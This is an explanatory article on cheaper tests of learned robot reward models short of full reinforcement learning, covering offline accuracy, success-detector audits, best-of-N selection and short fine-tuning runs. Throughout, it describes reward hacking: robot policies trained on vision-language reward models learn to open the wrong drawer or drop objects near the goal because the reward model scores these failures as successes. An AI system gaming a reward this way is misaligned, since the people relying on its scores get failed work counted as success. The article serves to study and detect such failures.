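# Testing learned robot rewards without full reinforcement-learning training

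## What lies between checking a reward's accuracy and training a robot on it?

A robot policy is the program that chooses a robot's actions from its observations, usually camera images and joint positions. Reinforcement learning improves a policy by trial and error. The robot attempts a task many times, each attempt receives a number called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-reward behavior more frequent. Roboticists have mostly had to provide rewards themselves, by writing a formula for each task or by watching and labeling the attempts. A learned reward model is a trained function that scores attempts instead, usually from video and a written instruction. Many current reward models are built from a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images or video together with text as input.

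A reward model can score episodes inaccurately, and training on inaccurate scores can make a policy worse. An easy way to check the model is to compare its scores with correct labels on a fixed set of recorded episodes; the agreement is called offline accuracy. Full training, the sure way to check, means running reinforcement learning on the reward until the planned budget is spent or performance levels off. *The Right Kind of Wrong* (Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj, 2026), a comparison of data sources for training robot rewards, describes real-world reinforcement learning as the most direct test of a reward model and also the most expensive. Five other tests fall between offline accuracy and full training.

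### One task: the middle drawer

Suppose a robot arm faces three drawers, the upper one already partly open, and the instruction is to open the middle one. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, built this task in a simulator to study what happens to a policy under a learned reward. One recorded attempt, from start to end, is a rollout. (Much of the literature says episode, trajectory or execution; the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) uses "episode" for the attempt and "trajectory" for the states, actions and rewards collected in it.)

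The simulator tracks the position of every drawer, which allows it to sort the rollouts into three groups. A rollout is a true success if the middle drawer has opened by at least 54 mm. True success is always judged by a simulator or a person, never by the reward model under test. A rollout is a wrong-object failure if the requested task fails and the robot has instead pulled the upper drawer more than 20 mm further out. The remaining rollouts are ordinary failures, most of which make little progress. One initial policy (the policy before any training on the reward under test) succeeded in 17.2% of rollouts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%.

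The reward model receives only some video frames and the instruction, not these measurements, and the training algorithm receives only the reward model's scores. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) defines the goal of reinforcement learning in the standard way, as finding the policy with the highest expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. This sum depends only on the rewards, so if pulling the upper drawer gets the same rewards as pulling the middle one, the algorithm won't favor either.

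### Scores, progress and verdicts

Reward models differ in what they output. RoboReward, the model family from Lee and colleagues, gives a single score from 1 to 5 at the end of an episode. A 1 means that the final state shows no change relevant to the goal, a 3 means good progress with major requirements unmet, and a 5 means that every requirement is met. Robometer, introduced in *ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026), gives two values at every frame, a progress value between 0 and 1 and a probability that the task is complete. A threshold turns that probability into a yes-or-no verdict, and a reward model used this way is called a success detector. Robometer can also compare two rollouts and pick the better one, which requires no absolute scale.

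Suppose a robot pulls the middle drawer halfway open and then bumps it shut. A correct end-of-episode score is 1, because the final state is the same as the first. Correct per-frame progress rises and then falls back, while a correct success detector outputs "no" throughout. Only the progress signal records the robot's temporary progress. The survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues for progress rewards mainly because a signal at the end cannot identify which actions moved the task forward and which undid earlier work.

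On three simulated manipulation tasks, Lee and colleagues found that policies learned much more slowly from a reward model trained to predict success or failure than from one trained to predict progress, whether on a five-step or continuous scale. Policies trained on the simulator's own success-or-failure signal did well, so the problem lay in learning to predict that signal. Predictions of success can also harm training when they determine when an attempt ends. Liang and colleagues used RoboReward's scores this way, and the model often gave the top score for picking up the wrong object. Each such error ended the attempt early and rewarded the mistake.

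### Why full training is expensive on a robot

One training run in *CriticHack* used 5,040 rollouts, an ordinary number in a simulator. *Practice Is Not Free* (Telrandhe and Sharma, 2026) capped each attempt in its tabletop experiments at 48 seconds. At that length, 5,040 rollouts would take 67 hours of robot time, not counting resets between attempts, such as closing a drawer. Hardware experiments therefore use far fewer attempts, and training methods that can learn from so few.

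Someone still has to reset the scene between attempts, for example by closing a drawer the robot has opened. Liang and colleagues automated the rewards and the end of each attempt but needed people for the resets. Two tasks can sometimes reset each other, as when Telrandhe and Sharma had one policy put a cube in a tray and another take it out. In their first unattended session, the second policy got stuck, twice hovering a centimeter or two above the cube, and the scheduling program had no rule to stop it from trying forever. Objects also fall off tables, which can leave the scene unrecoverable. *CRONOS* (2026), a benchmark for robot learning with few resets, found that as the number of resets grew, only the methods that restored every unrecoverable scene kept improving.

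Training a robot often also requires a person to watch. In *Mulligan* (Ankile, Dong and colleagues, 2026), an operator places the objects for each supervised episode, watches the attempt and takes over when the policy goes wrong. A learned reward reduces this work but doesn't always eliminate it. For example, Thiruvenkadam and colleagues combined their reward models' progress scores with a human success label for every training episode.

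Training also wears down the robot and the objects it handles, because every attempt moves the joints and a half-trained policy can push hard in the wrong direction. *Models Matter* (Voigt and Haddadin, 2026) reports that, during two years of work with 22 robot arms on tight-fitting plugs, keys and connectors, reinforcement learning without built-in knowledge of contact forces repeatedly destroyed the parts. The damage depends heavily on the task, since drawers are harder to damage than electrical connectors.

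Random seeds multiply the number of training runs needed to compare rewards. A seed fixes the chance elements of a run, such as which variations the policy tries, and two runs that differ only in their seed can produce different policies. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes peg-insertion policies, some of which learned to turn the peg around by dropping it above the hole and grasping it again. This worked in simulation but transferred poorly to a real robot. One run per reward is therefore not enough to tell whether a better result came from the reward or the seed. Comparing four rewards on one task with three seeds each takes twelve full training runs.

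### The ladder of tests

From cheapest to dearest, the tests run as follows.

1. Offline accuracy: score a fixed set of recorded episodes and compare the scores with correct labels; no policy runs and none changes.
2. Audit of a success detector: run the policy that is due for training, have a simulator or a person judge each fresh rollout, and count the detector's errors; the policy does not change.
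3. Prediction from the initial policy's rollouts: sort those rollouts by outcome, compare the rewards that the outcomes earn, and work out which of them training should make more frequent; the policy does not change.
4. Best-of-N selection: draw N candidates from the policy, keep the one that the reward model scores highest, and measure the true success of what was kept; the policy itself does not change, although the robot behaves differently if the selection happens while it acts.
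5. Reward-filtered behavior cloning: train a policy to imitate only those recorded rollouts or segments that score highly, then run it; the policy changes, on data that stay fixed.
6. Short fine-tuning run: start reinforcement learning on the reward and stop after a small part of the full budget; the policy changes and collects new rollouts as it does so.
7. Full training: carry the same process to the end of the budget; the policy changes as far as the reward will take it.

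The order reflects how much effort each method usually takes, but it can change in practice. Best-of-N selection takes little more work than scoring the rollouts if a laboratory already has them and knows their outcomes. Behavior cloning on old data needs no new data collection, but evaluating the new policy takes robot time.

More demanding tests also change which rollouts the reward model has to score, and this matters more than the extra effort they take. Offline accuracy is often measured on other robots' behavior or other policies' mistakes. Thiruvenkadam and colleagues, for instance, took their 250 test episodes from two policies, neither of which they went on to train. An audit or a prediction from the initial policy uses rollouts from the policy that will be trained, where the mix of errors may be quite different. *GroundedDream* (2026), which trains policies inside a learned simulation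 of the world, reports a success classifier that judged 468 of 500 held-out simulator rollouts correctly, an accuracy of 93.6%. Its counts imply 24 false positives among 224 failures. The classifier therefore had a false-positive rate (the share of failures it calls successes) of about 11%, and training rewards the policy for these failures.

Best-of-N selection tests a reward model's highest scores, because it keeps only the top-scoring rollout out of N. If the model's worst mistakes are among those high scores, a larger N will find more of them. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) shows this on a simulated drawer task, with single actions instead of whole rollouts. With a scorer trained on 500 comparisons, choosing among 16 candidate actions produced a return of 530, compared with 755 for taking one noisy action without selection. A scorer trained on 2,000 comparisons beat the single action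 at every N tried.

Behavior cloning lets the reward model's scores influence a policy, but the policy can only copy recorded behavior. *TOPReward* (2026) used the reward to weight each piece of a demonstration instead of keeping or discarding it, and improved on plain imitation in six real-robot tasks. The demonstrations were noisy but contained little of the behavior a policy produces when it optimizes for reward. Only the two reinforcement-learning tests let the policy produce new behavior in response to the scores, so only they can reveal an exploit that the initial policy never showed.

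### Three meanings of "predicts"

A claim that a test short of full training predicts the result of that training may mean one of three things. The test may predict the ranking of several rewards by the policies they will produce, the improvement a given reward will bring to the current policy, or the harm from training if it makes some unwanted behavior more common, regardless of the success rate. A laboratory choosing between five published reward models needs the ranking. A laboratory with a single reward and a working robot needs to know about improvement, and it needs to know about harm before the robot operates near other people's belongings.

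Across 15 pairs of reward and task, Thiruvenkadam and colleagues found that their two offline measures were only loosely related to success after training, too loosely to rank the decent rewards. The measures could still expose a harmful reward. The one pair that did badly on both was unadapted Robometer on a cup-stacking task, where training on the robot lowered the policy's success rate from 45% to 5%. Some cups in the scene were already stacked, and Robometer gave about half the full score before any cup had moved.

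How much a reward model improves a policy can also vary with the task. Using the same kind of base policy, the same training algorithm and Robometer again, Liang and colleagues raised success from 20% to 85% on a different task. *SOLE-R1* (2026), which trains robots on the scores of a video-reasoning model, separates two ways a reward can fail to improve a policy. One is reward hacking, where the reward model scores an attempt as successful although the robot has failed. The other is a reward too flat or noisy to learn from, where neither the score nor the robot's performance improves. Counting false positives should expose a reward prone to hacking, but it could miss one that is too flat or noisy.

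Harm is the easiest of the three to overlook, because it can grow while the other measures look good. In the drawer task, Robometer separated successes from failures well on the initial policy's rollouts. Training on it raised true success by 10.2 percentage points, but it also raised wrong-object failures by 10.9 points. When Luo and colleagues trained on the simulator's own measure of task completion instead, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-object failures hardly changed. The harm from training on Robometer differs from overoptimization, the stage at which a higher learned reward goes with lower true success, because true success was still rising.

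Luo and colleagues could use the initial policy's rollouts to predict the growth in wrong-object failures, and their test was correct in all nine studies where they tried it. The test detects only harm, however. It flagged the reward in four of the drawer studies, and in all four that reward also improved the policy's success rate, so a flag does not mean the reward won't help.

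## How far does accuracy on recorded episodes already predict the trained policy?

Scoring recorded episodes takes no robot time, and public benchmarks come with correct labels. RoboRewardBench, which Lee and colleagues released alongside their reward models, holds 2,831 episodes from 14 types of robot, and a person has checked every label. A laboratory can measure a new reward model's accuracy just by running it on those videos and comparing its scores with the labels. A test that needs fresh rollouts is worth running only if it predicts the trained policy's performance better than this accuracy figure does, or reveals something the figure leaves out.

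### Three measures of offline accuracy

RoboRewardBench uses the mean absolute error (MAE). For N episodes with correct labels rᵢ and predicted labels r̂ᵢ, all whole numbers from 1 to 5,

MAE = (1/N) Σ |r̂ᵢ − rᵢ|.

An MAE of 0.5 may mean that half the scores are off by one level, or that one in eight is off by four. If the five labels were equally common, a model that always answered 3 would have an MAE of 1.2. RoboReward 8B, the larger of the team's two models (8 billion parameters versus 4 billion), has the lowest MAE of the 22 models compared, at 0.665. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind model trained for robotics, ranks eleventh at 0.906.

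Per-frame progress needs a different measure, value-order correlation, which correlates the predicted progress at each frame in a video of a successful attempt with the frame's position in time. It equals 1 if the prediction rises in a straight line from start to finish. A model that only tracked elapsed time would score 1, so a high value doesn't show that a model can recognize a failure.

Kendall's tau fills that gap by comparing rollouts with each other. Liang and colleagues took failed, partly successful and successful rollouts of the same task and checked whether the final rewards put them in the right order. With C pairs in the right order, D in the wrong order and P pairs in all,

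τ = (C − D)/P.

A tied pair counts toward neither C nor D. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.64 means 82% of the pairs are in the right order. Robometer scored 0.64 on 976 recordings that none of the compared models had trained on. On the same recordings, RoboReward 4B scored 0.50 and RoboReward 8B scored 0.47.

These measures can disagree badly. Liang and colleagues fine-tuned a general-purpose VLM on a dataset of robot failures and compared it with Robometer as released. The VLM had a higher value-order correlation than Robometer (0.73 against 0.65) but a much lower tau (0.10 against 0.44). The VLM's final rewards for successes and failures differed on average by less than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a policy could hardly have learned the task from them.

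MAE and tau also rank the two RoboReward models differently. The 8B model has a much lower MAE on RoboRewardBench than the 4B model (0.665 against 0.845), but a slightly lower tau on the recordings of Liang and colleagues. Even within RoboRewardBench, the ranking depends on which episodes are used. On the subset of 100 episodes recorded with the WidowX, a small, inexpensive robot arm, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini has an MAE of 0.53, RoboReward 8B 0.77 and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.00. (GPT-5 mini also helped to generate and filter the benchmark's labels, which may favor it.) A laboratory with a WidowX would therefore choose a different model if it used the MAE for its own robot instead of the overall MAE.

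The difficulty of the recorded comparisons also matters. Liang and colleagues gave Robometer pairs of videos in which only one robot was doing the instructed task, and it picked the right video 97.6% of the time. Training a policy on Robometer's rewards still increased wrong-object failures in the drawer task of Luo and colleagues. Two videos of different tasks usually differ in many ways, but opening the upper drawer looks almost the same as opening the middle one.

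### Where the more accurate reward gave the better policy

The strongest evidence that offline accuracy predicts the trained policy's success comes from a simulator. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a VLM to score progress in three tasks from Robomimic, a set of simulated manipulation problems, and saved checkpoints at several stages of fine-tuning. They measured the error of each checkpoint and of the original VLM on held-out episodes, then ran reinforcement learning to convergence with each model's scores as the reward. Accuracy and the trained policies' final success correlated at r = 0.83.

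This correlation is high, but it comes from an easy case. The text does not say how many reward models were compared, and all of them are stages of one model, from a VLM with no training on these tasks to the fully trained version. Most sensible measures would correlate with the results over so wide a range. A laboratory choosing between finished models faces a narrower one, since the five best on RoboRewardBench have errors between 0.665 and 0.851. Checkpoints of one model also share their training data, output format and probably many of their typical mistakes. Separately developed rewards have less in common, which may partly explain why Thiruvenkadam and colleagues found only a loose relation across their 15 pairs of reward and task.

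Lee and colleagues then compared rewards on a real WidowX arm in two tasks, moving a toy monkey onto a towel and pulling a drawer open. The initial policy had learned from demonstrations and rarely succeeded at either. Training lasted 6,000 steps, with at most 70 steps per attempt, so each run had at least 86 attempts. The team tested every resulting policy in 20 trials per task.

| Reward used in training | MAE on RoboRewardBench | Success, monkey | Success, drawer |
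|---|---|---|---|
| None (initial policy) | – | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 50% | 80% |
| Human labels | – | 75% | 90% |

The more accurate of the two learned rewards gave the better policy on both tasks. But with only two rewards, a coin toss would have predicted the order on a given task half the time. GPT-5 mini would have been an informative third reward because it had lower error on WidowX recordings, but the team did not train a policy on it. The distance to human labels is also hard to interpret, because people gave a 0 or a 1 while the models gave scores from 1 to 5.

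Some of Gemini Robotics-ER's mistakes on these tasks suggest why its rewards trained the policy poorly. It gave the top score to an attempt that left the drawer closed, and a 2 to one that opened it. It also gave the top score when the gripper was still holding the monkey above the towel. When Lee and colleagues asked it to describe the video of the closed drawer, it wrote that the fingers had closed around the handle and that the arm had pulled the box along. It described the scene correctly but reported the usual outcome, although the drawer had stayed closed.

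Liang and colleagues also tried RoboReward 4B on a task they had used for Robometer, in which a Franka, another type of robot arm, had to take a bowl out of a cluttered dish rack and put it on the table. After about 40 minutes of training, success had risen from 20% to 85% with Robometer but reached only 55% with RoboReward. In a second task, the robot had to put corn into a pot and then put the lid on. Success rose from 20% to 70% with Robometer and stayed at 20% with RoboReward. Robometer, which also ranks higher by Kendall's tau, did better in both tasks.

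The tau values, 0.50 for RoboReward and 0.64 for Robometer, don't reflect how much the two differed as success detectors during training in the bowl experiment. RoboReward gave 45 false verdicts of success and 6 correct ones, while Robometer gave 18 correct ones and no false ones. Surprisingly, RoboReward still helped. The policy improved from 20% to 55% even though nearly nine in ten of RoboReward's success verdicts were wrong.

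In the corn task, the same kind of error made training fail. The initial policy tended to drop the corn near the pot, and RoboReward often gave this the top score. The program then moved on to the lid. By the end of training, the policy was dropping corn into various parts of the dish rack.

### A comparison that reversed the order

*RoboStep* (Zhang, Yi and colleagues, 2026) trained policies on 75 simulated tasks and found the opposite order for the two rewards. The policies started from random behavior and learned with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. For each task, only the reward changed, while the policy network, training budget and evaluation stayed the same. The tasks come from Meta-World and ManiSkill, which mostly involve solid objects, and SoftGym, which involves cloth, rope and water. For SoftGym, the percentages are normalized performance scores instead of success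 rates.

| Reward | Meta-World (50 tasks) | ManiSkill (19) | SoftGym (6) | All 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each benchmark's own reward | about 82% | 31.0% | 57.7% | 67.0% |
| Paid only when the task is complete | 7.5% | 3.2% | 37.2% | 8.8% |
| RoboReward | 9.1% | 5.9% | 7.3% | 8.1% |
| Robometer | 5.5% | 1.1% | 6.1% | 4.4% |
| RoboStep with a VLM verifier | 53.5% | 40.3% | 38.3% | 49.0% |

RoboReward outperformed Robometer on all three collections. Neither beat a reward given only for completing the task, but for RoboReward that result depends on SoftGym. Over the other 69 tasks, RoboReward averages 8.2%, the completion reward 6.3%, and Robometer 4.3%.

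RoboStep's 49% can't be fairly compared with the scores of the two visual rewards, RoboReward and Robometer, because they had only images, while RoboStep also used positions and distances from the simulator. In RoboStep, a VLM divides the task into steps and writes a reward formula for each using these measurements. A second VLM uses images only to judge whether a step is complete. The comparison between RoboReward and Robometer doesn't have this problem, but both scored so low that their order tells us more about which one failed less often than about which one teaches better.

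The starting policy could explain the reversal. In the real-robot experiments, the initial policy could already reach and grasp. Both teams used DSRL, an algorithm that leaves such a policy unchanged and learns which noise to give it as input, since the policy turns noise into actions. The robot therefore keeps moving much as it did in the demonstrations, and the reward model scores fairly ordinary attempts. A policy that starts from random behavior produces long stretches of aimless motion and can drift into positions that no recorded episode contains.

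Liang and colleagues did train some policies from random behavior. On two tasks in the LIBERO simulator, they compared three versions of Robometer that differed in training data and method. Policies learned fastest with the version that had the highest tau (0.92, against 0.74 and 0.63), needing two to four times fewer samples than with a plain success reward. So accuracy can still predict training results when a policy starts from random behavior. But the team had trained these versions on other tasks in the same simulator. It had also picked two tasks, closing a drawer and closing a microwave, on which policies trained with the plain success reward eventually succeed nearly 100% of the time. Most of the 75 tasks in *RoboStep* are harder than that for a policy that starts from random behavior.

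Simulated images may also contribute, since reward models are trained mostly on real video, but they are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Robometer's training data included several simulators, while RoboReward's came only from real robots. On successful Meta-World videos, Robometer's value-order correlation is 0.93, against 0.78 for RoboReward 8B. If unfamiliar images were the main problem, RoboReward should have been affected more. However, a high correlation on successful videos doesn't show that Robometer can score the failed and aimless attempts of an untrained policy.

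How each team turned the scores into a reward probably matters too. Lee and colleagues used RoboReward as intended, with one score at the end of the attempt. Zhang and colleagues queried it every 10 steps on a video of the unfinished attempt and used the latest score as the reward for every step in between. They did the same with Robometer, so up to nine actions in a row receive a reward based on an earlier moment.

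The sign of the reward differed as well. Suppose Robometer gives a progress of 0.5 while the robot holds an object halfway to its goal. In the *RoboStep* setup, 100 steps in that position give a total reward of 100 × 0.5 = 50, ignoring discounting. In their bowl experiment, Liang and colleagues subtracted 1 at every step until the success detector reported success, so the same 100 steps give 100 × (0.5 − 1) = −50. The same scores therefore reward waiting in one setup and penalize it in the other. A false report of success also ends the penalty, which makes RoboReward's 45 errors more harmful than they would be if there were no penalty.

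Another experiment in *RoboStep* shows how much such choices can matter. Zhang and colleagues combined a fixed set of reward formulas for 18 tasks in two ways. One version rewarded only the current step, with a bonus for completing it, and the other rewarded all steps at once. They also varied whether the policy received the number of the current step as an input. On Meta-World, the step-by-step version scored 92% and the all-steps version 63% when the policy had the step number. Removing that input reversed the ranking, with the all-steps version slightly ahead at 53% to 46%.

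None of the three teams trained policies with both Robometer and RoboReward on the same tasks from both a pretrained and a random start, so the causes of the reversal cannot be separated. The results do show that final performance depends on the training method as well as the reward. Ranking rewards by accuracy may therefore give the correct order for one method and the wrong order for another. Evidence from fine-tuning a competent policy should not guide the choice of a reward for training from scratch.

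### Why a low average error is no guarantee

Mistakes of the same size can affect training differently, but an average error counts them equally. Zhang and colleagues showed this by adding artificial errors to the verifier that decides when a step is complete. With no errors, the policies succeeded in 94% of trials. When the verifier rejected 30% of completed steps, success fell to 66%. When it accepted 30% of incomplete steps, success fell to 22%. A wrongly rejected step can pass at the next check, but wrongly accepting a step gives the policy a bonus and moves it on to a step it isn't ready for.

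Theory gives a more general reason for caution. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) prove that a sufficiently low expected error for a reward model on its data guarantees low regret for the policy trained on that model. But they also prove that for any fixed error above zero, there are realistic data distributions for which a policy can be optimal under the learned reward and still have high regret. Regret is the true reward that a policy loses compared with the best possible policy.

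A reward model can have a low error on recorded episodes and still give top scores to a policy that never succeeds. Suppose there are 1,000 recorded attempts to put a toy on a towel. In 10 of them the robot holds the toy above the towel without letting go, and the reward model gives these a 5 where the correct label is 1. It scores the other 990 correctly. Its MAE is 10 × 4/1,000 = 0.04, far lower than that of any model on RoboRewardBench. Yet a policy that always holds the toy above the towel gets the top score every time without ever succeeding, and letting go would not increase its reward during training.

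The problem is hard to see in the recordings because this behavior makes up only 1% of them. If training makes it the policy's usual behavior, it makes up nearly all of the new rollouts, and the same reward model's error on those rollouts approaches 4.

By the same arithmetic, if a behavior makes up a share p of the recordings and the average error is E, the average error on that behavior can be as high as E/p. To guarantee that it stays below one level for every behavior that makes up at least 1% of the data, E has to be below 0.01. At RoboReward 8B's error of 0.665, a behavior that makes up a sixth of the recordings could in principle be wrong by the full four levels. Real errors are more spread out than that, and the theorem doesn't establish how often bad cases occur. But no reward model in these comparisons is close to accurate enough for this kind of guarantee to help.

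Keeping the trained policy close to the initial one is a common safeguard, particularly for language models, but Fluri and colleagues show that similar problems persist with it. If the initial policy occasionally produces the overrated behavior, a small change to the policy may be enough to make that behavior common.

### Comparing rewards without training a policy

Researchers looked for better offline comparisons before VLM rewards existed. One difficulty is that two rewards can differ at every step and still favor the same policies. For example, one can give each state s a value φ(s) and add γφ(s′) − φ(s) to the reward for every move from s to s′. Over a long attempt, the discounted additions cancel except for −φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state and so is the same for every policy. This change would produce a large step-by-step error without affecting which policies the reward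 favors.

*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2022) proposed a distance between rewards, called DARD, that ignores such changes. It uses an approximate model of how the environment changes from one state to the next to put both rewards into a standard form, and then compares them. An earlier method standardized rewards using arbitrary pairs of states, including impossible ones, such as a drawer that is closed at one moment and fully open at the next. Learned rewards are unreliable on such pairs, so DARD uses only transitions that could plausibly happen. In simulated physical tasks, it predicted the performance of trained policies better than the earlier comparisons did.

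DARD needs a correct reward to compare against and a model of the environment's dynamics. A simulator can supply both. A laboratory training a real robot from camera images would have to build the dynamics model first, and it usually has success labels for whole attempts instead of a correct reward for each step.

A simpler comparison uses several existing policies instead of a dynamics model. A laboratory runs each policy, ranks them by average learned reward and by true success, and computes Kendall's tau between the two rankings. Averaging over many rollouts reduces the noise in individual scores. But a reward that ranks five existing policies perfectly can still overrate a behavior that all five rarely show.

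## What should an audit of a success detector on fresh rollouts check?

An audit compares a success detector's outputs with the true outcomes of fresh rollouts from the policy a laboratory is about to train. It requires only robot time and labeling.

### Running the audit

The rollouts should use the starting positions, instruction, cameras and time limit planned for training. A simulator or a person determines whether each rollout succeeded and, if it failed, records how. People should label the rollouts before they see the detector's outputs, which could sway them in doubtful cases. The laboratory then runs the detector at the threshold planned for training and counts four outcomes: recognized successes, missed successes, recognized failures, and failures misclassified as successes (false positives).

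Labeling attempts on a real robot can take little extra work, because someone usually has to reset the scene anyway. In *VLAW*, which trains policies partly on generated video, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) recorded success or failure at every reset. The robot time needed depends on the task. In *SARM2*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave a robot two minutes to clean a small whiteboard, so 100 attempts would take up to three hours and 20 minutes, plus resets.

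The notes on how attempts failed matter because an overall error rate can hide a type of failure that the detector always accepts. In the drawer task, the initial policy succeeded in 17.2% of rollouts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. A detector that accepted every wrong drawer and made no other mistakes would classify about 86% of the rollouts correctly and have a false-positive rate of 14.1/82.8 = 17%. Those figures look tolerable even though the policy would earn the same reward for opening the wrong drawer as for opening the right one.

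The types of failure to record depend on the task. In tests of failure detection, Liang and colleagues distinguished drops and spills, attempts that stall or go back and forth, and smooth movements that carry out the wrong instruction, such as putting a cup down instead of pouring from it. Near misses should be a separate category because a camera may barely show the difference between corn in a pot and corn beside it.

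### From error rates to success rates

*GroundedDream* gives the full counts for its success classifier on 500 simulator rollouts.

| | Classifier: success | Classifier: failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True success | 268 | 8 | 276 |
| True failure | 24 | 200 | 224 |
| Total | 292 | 208 | 500 |

The detection rate, the share of true successes that the classifier recognizes, is 268/276 = 97.1%. The false-positive rate is 24/224 = 10.7%. The success rate based on the classifier alone is 292/500 = 58.4%, while the true rate is 276/500 = 55.2%. The gap is small partly because the 8 missed successes offset a third of the 24 false positives.

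At these rates, the classifier's acceptances are much less reliable when the policy rarely succeeds. If a policy with a true success rate of 10% makes 1,000 attempts, the classifier accepts 97 of the 100 successes and 96 of the 900 failures. The policy then appears to succeed 19% of the time, and about half of its apparent successes are false. A 10% success rate is a realistic starting point, since the policies that Lee and colleagues trained on a real robot began at 5% and 10%.

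If the error rates are known, the true success rate can be recovered from the apparent one. Let p be the true rate, a the apparent rate, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate. Then

a = pd + (1 − p)f, and so p = (a − f)/(d − f).

For the table above, (0.584 − 0.107)/(0.971 − 0.107) = 0.552, which is the true rate.

The correction works poorly when d and f are close, because dividing by a small difference magnifies sampling error. If they are equal, the verdicts contain no information about success. Small audits also make the correction unreliable and can produce corrected rates below zero. *GroundedDream* tested a classifier on 15 rollouts for each of its real-robot tasks. The initial policies succeeded 31% of the time on average, which leaves about 10 failures per task. A single false positive therefore moves the estimate of f by about 10 percentage points, and any confidence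 interval around it is wide.

A more serious problem is that f depends on the mix of failures. Suppose the robot never reaches the object in nine out of ten failures, and the detector accepts 2% of these. The rest are near misses, and the detector accepts 89% of them, so f = 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.89 = 10.7%. If training then improves the robot's reaching until near misses make up half of the failures, f rises to 45.5% even though the detector hasn't changed. If the policy truly succeeds half of the time, its apparent success rate is 71%, and correcting it with the old rates lowers it only to 70%.

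Even a perfect correction repairs only the average. Training uses the individual verdicts, and the formula can't tell which of them are wrong.

### Why the rollouts must come from the current policy

A detector's error rates describe its performance on one policy's behavior in one task. *GE-Sim 2.0* (2026), a video simulator for robots, includes a success detector built on Robometer's design. On real videos of six tasks, with 20 episodes each, the detector judged 87% of episodes correctly, but its accuracy was 100% for pouring water and 60% for folding towels. On videos generated by the simulator, its average accuracy fell to 79%.

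The same experiments show why an audit should report the two-by-two table alongside accuracy. Qwen3.5-122B, a much larger general-purpose VLM, judged 50% of the mirror-cleaning videos correctly without identifying the moment of success in any of them. A detector that always outputs "failure" would also be 50% accurate if half of the attempts failed.

*GroundedDream* rechecked its rewards as the policy changed. The policy trained in generated video, and the team replayed its actions in an ordinary simulator to see whether they really worked. They measured agreement with F1, which for a given verdict is

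F1 = 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN),

where TP counts the correct uses of that verdict, FP the wrong uses, and FN the rollouts that should have received it but didn't. Macro-F1 averages the F1 for "success" and the F1 for "failure". On one bowl-placing task, it was 70% before training, 73% after 25 rounds and 86% after 50, with 512 rollouts each time. The table of 500 simulator rollouts works out at 93.5%, although it covers ten tasks.

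Agreement rose in this case, but a 16-point change during one training run shows how quickly an audit can go out of date. Part of the disagreement came from the generated video, not the classifier. When the team moved a bowl outside the range of positions in the training data, the policy failed in all 25 simulator attempts, but the same classifier put the policy's success rate at 36% in video generated by an earlier version of the video model. An audit on real or simulator video would miss such errors, so a laboratory that trains in generated video also needs to replay actions.

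Audited rollouts can also improve the detector. Guo and colleagues found an off-the-shelf VLM too inaccurate and fine-tuned it on labeled rollouts from their own policy. After fine-tuning, the laboratory needs new rollouts for the next audit, because the detector was trained on the old ones.

### Two tests on real-robot rollouts

Liang and colleagues tested failure detection on 100 rollouts of a Franka arm in the DROID setup, a standard arrangement of arm and cameras. The rollouts covered seven tasks and included 30 successes and 70 failures. With failure as the positive class, Robometer had an average F1 of 0.81 and RoboReward 4B had 0.74. Each model's F1 varied across tasks by much more than this difference. Robometer ranged from 0.58 for folding a towel to 0.94 for moving a banana, and RoboReward ranged from 0.40 to 0.95.

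F1 is a poor summary here because failures are so common. A detector that called all 100 rollouts failures would be right about 70 and score 2 × 70/(2 × 70 + 30) = 0.82. (VLAC, an earlier reward model, came close to doing that but has a published F1 of 0.16. Its error rates fit that number only if success was the verdict of interest in its case.) The separate rates are more useful:

| | False-positive rate | Detection rate |
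|---|---|---|
| Robometer, average | 23% | 70% |
| RoboReward 4B, average | 31% | 63% |
| Robometer, folding a towel | 46% | 56% |
| RoboReward 4B, pulling a tissue | 45% | 0% |

For the towel, d − f is only 0.10, so correcting an apparent success rate would multiply its sampling error by ten. For the tissue, RoboReward accepted nearly half of the failures and none of the successes.

Robometer's 23% also contrasts with the bowl experiment, where it had no false positives during training. The tasks, policies and decision rules all differed. In the failure test, a drop in predicted progress could count as a failure, while in training only the success probability could end an attempt. An audit should use exactly the rule that training will use.

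Chen and colleagues used a different protocol to ensure that every kind of outcome appears. They saved a policy at several stages of its training and collected 12 successful, 12 partly successful and 12 failed rollouts per task. Each reward model then sorted the 36 rollouts into the three groups. A rollout counted as a success if its final progress exceeded 0.8 and its average progress over the last third exceeded 0.6. The score is the number of correct classifications minus the number of incorrect ones, divided by 36, so random guessing gives about −0.33.

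SARM2, the team's reward model, scored 0.833 for folding shorts and 0.667 for cleaning the whiteboard, or 33 and 30 correct out of 36. Robometer got 22 and 16 correct, and 30 and 18 after fine-tuning on the team's tasks. TOPReward got 14 and 10, fewer on the whiteboard task than the 12 expected from guessing. The team attributes the general-purpose models' poor results mainly to overoptimistic estimates.

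Including partial successes is a good idea, since they are the failures a detector is most likely to accept. But the score treats all mistakes alike, so calling a failure a partial success lowers the score as much as calling it a full success, though only the second mistake would trigger a success reward. Equal-sized groups also don't reflect the policy's actual mix of outcomes. A laboratory using this design should report error rates for each group and weight them by how often the current policy produces each outcome.

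### Same rollout, different wording

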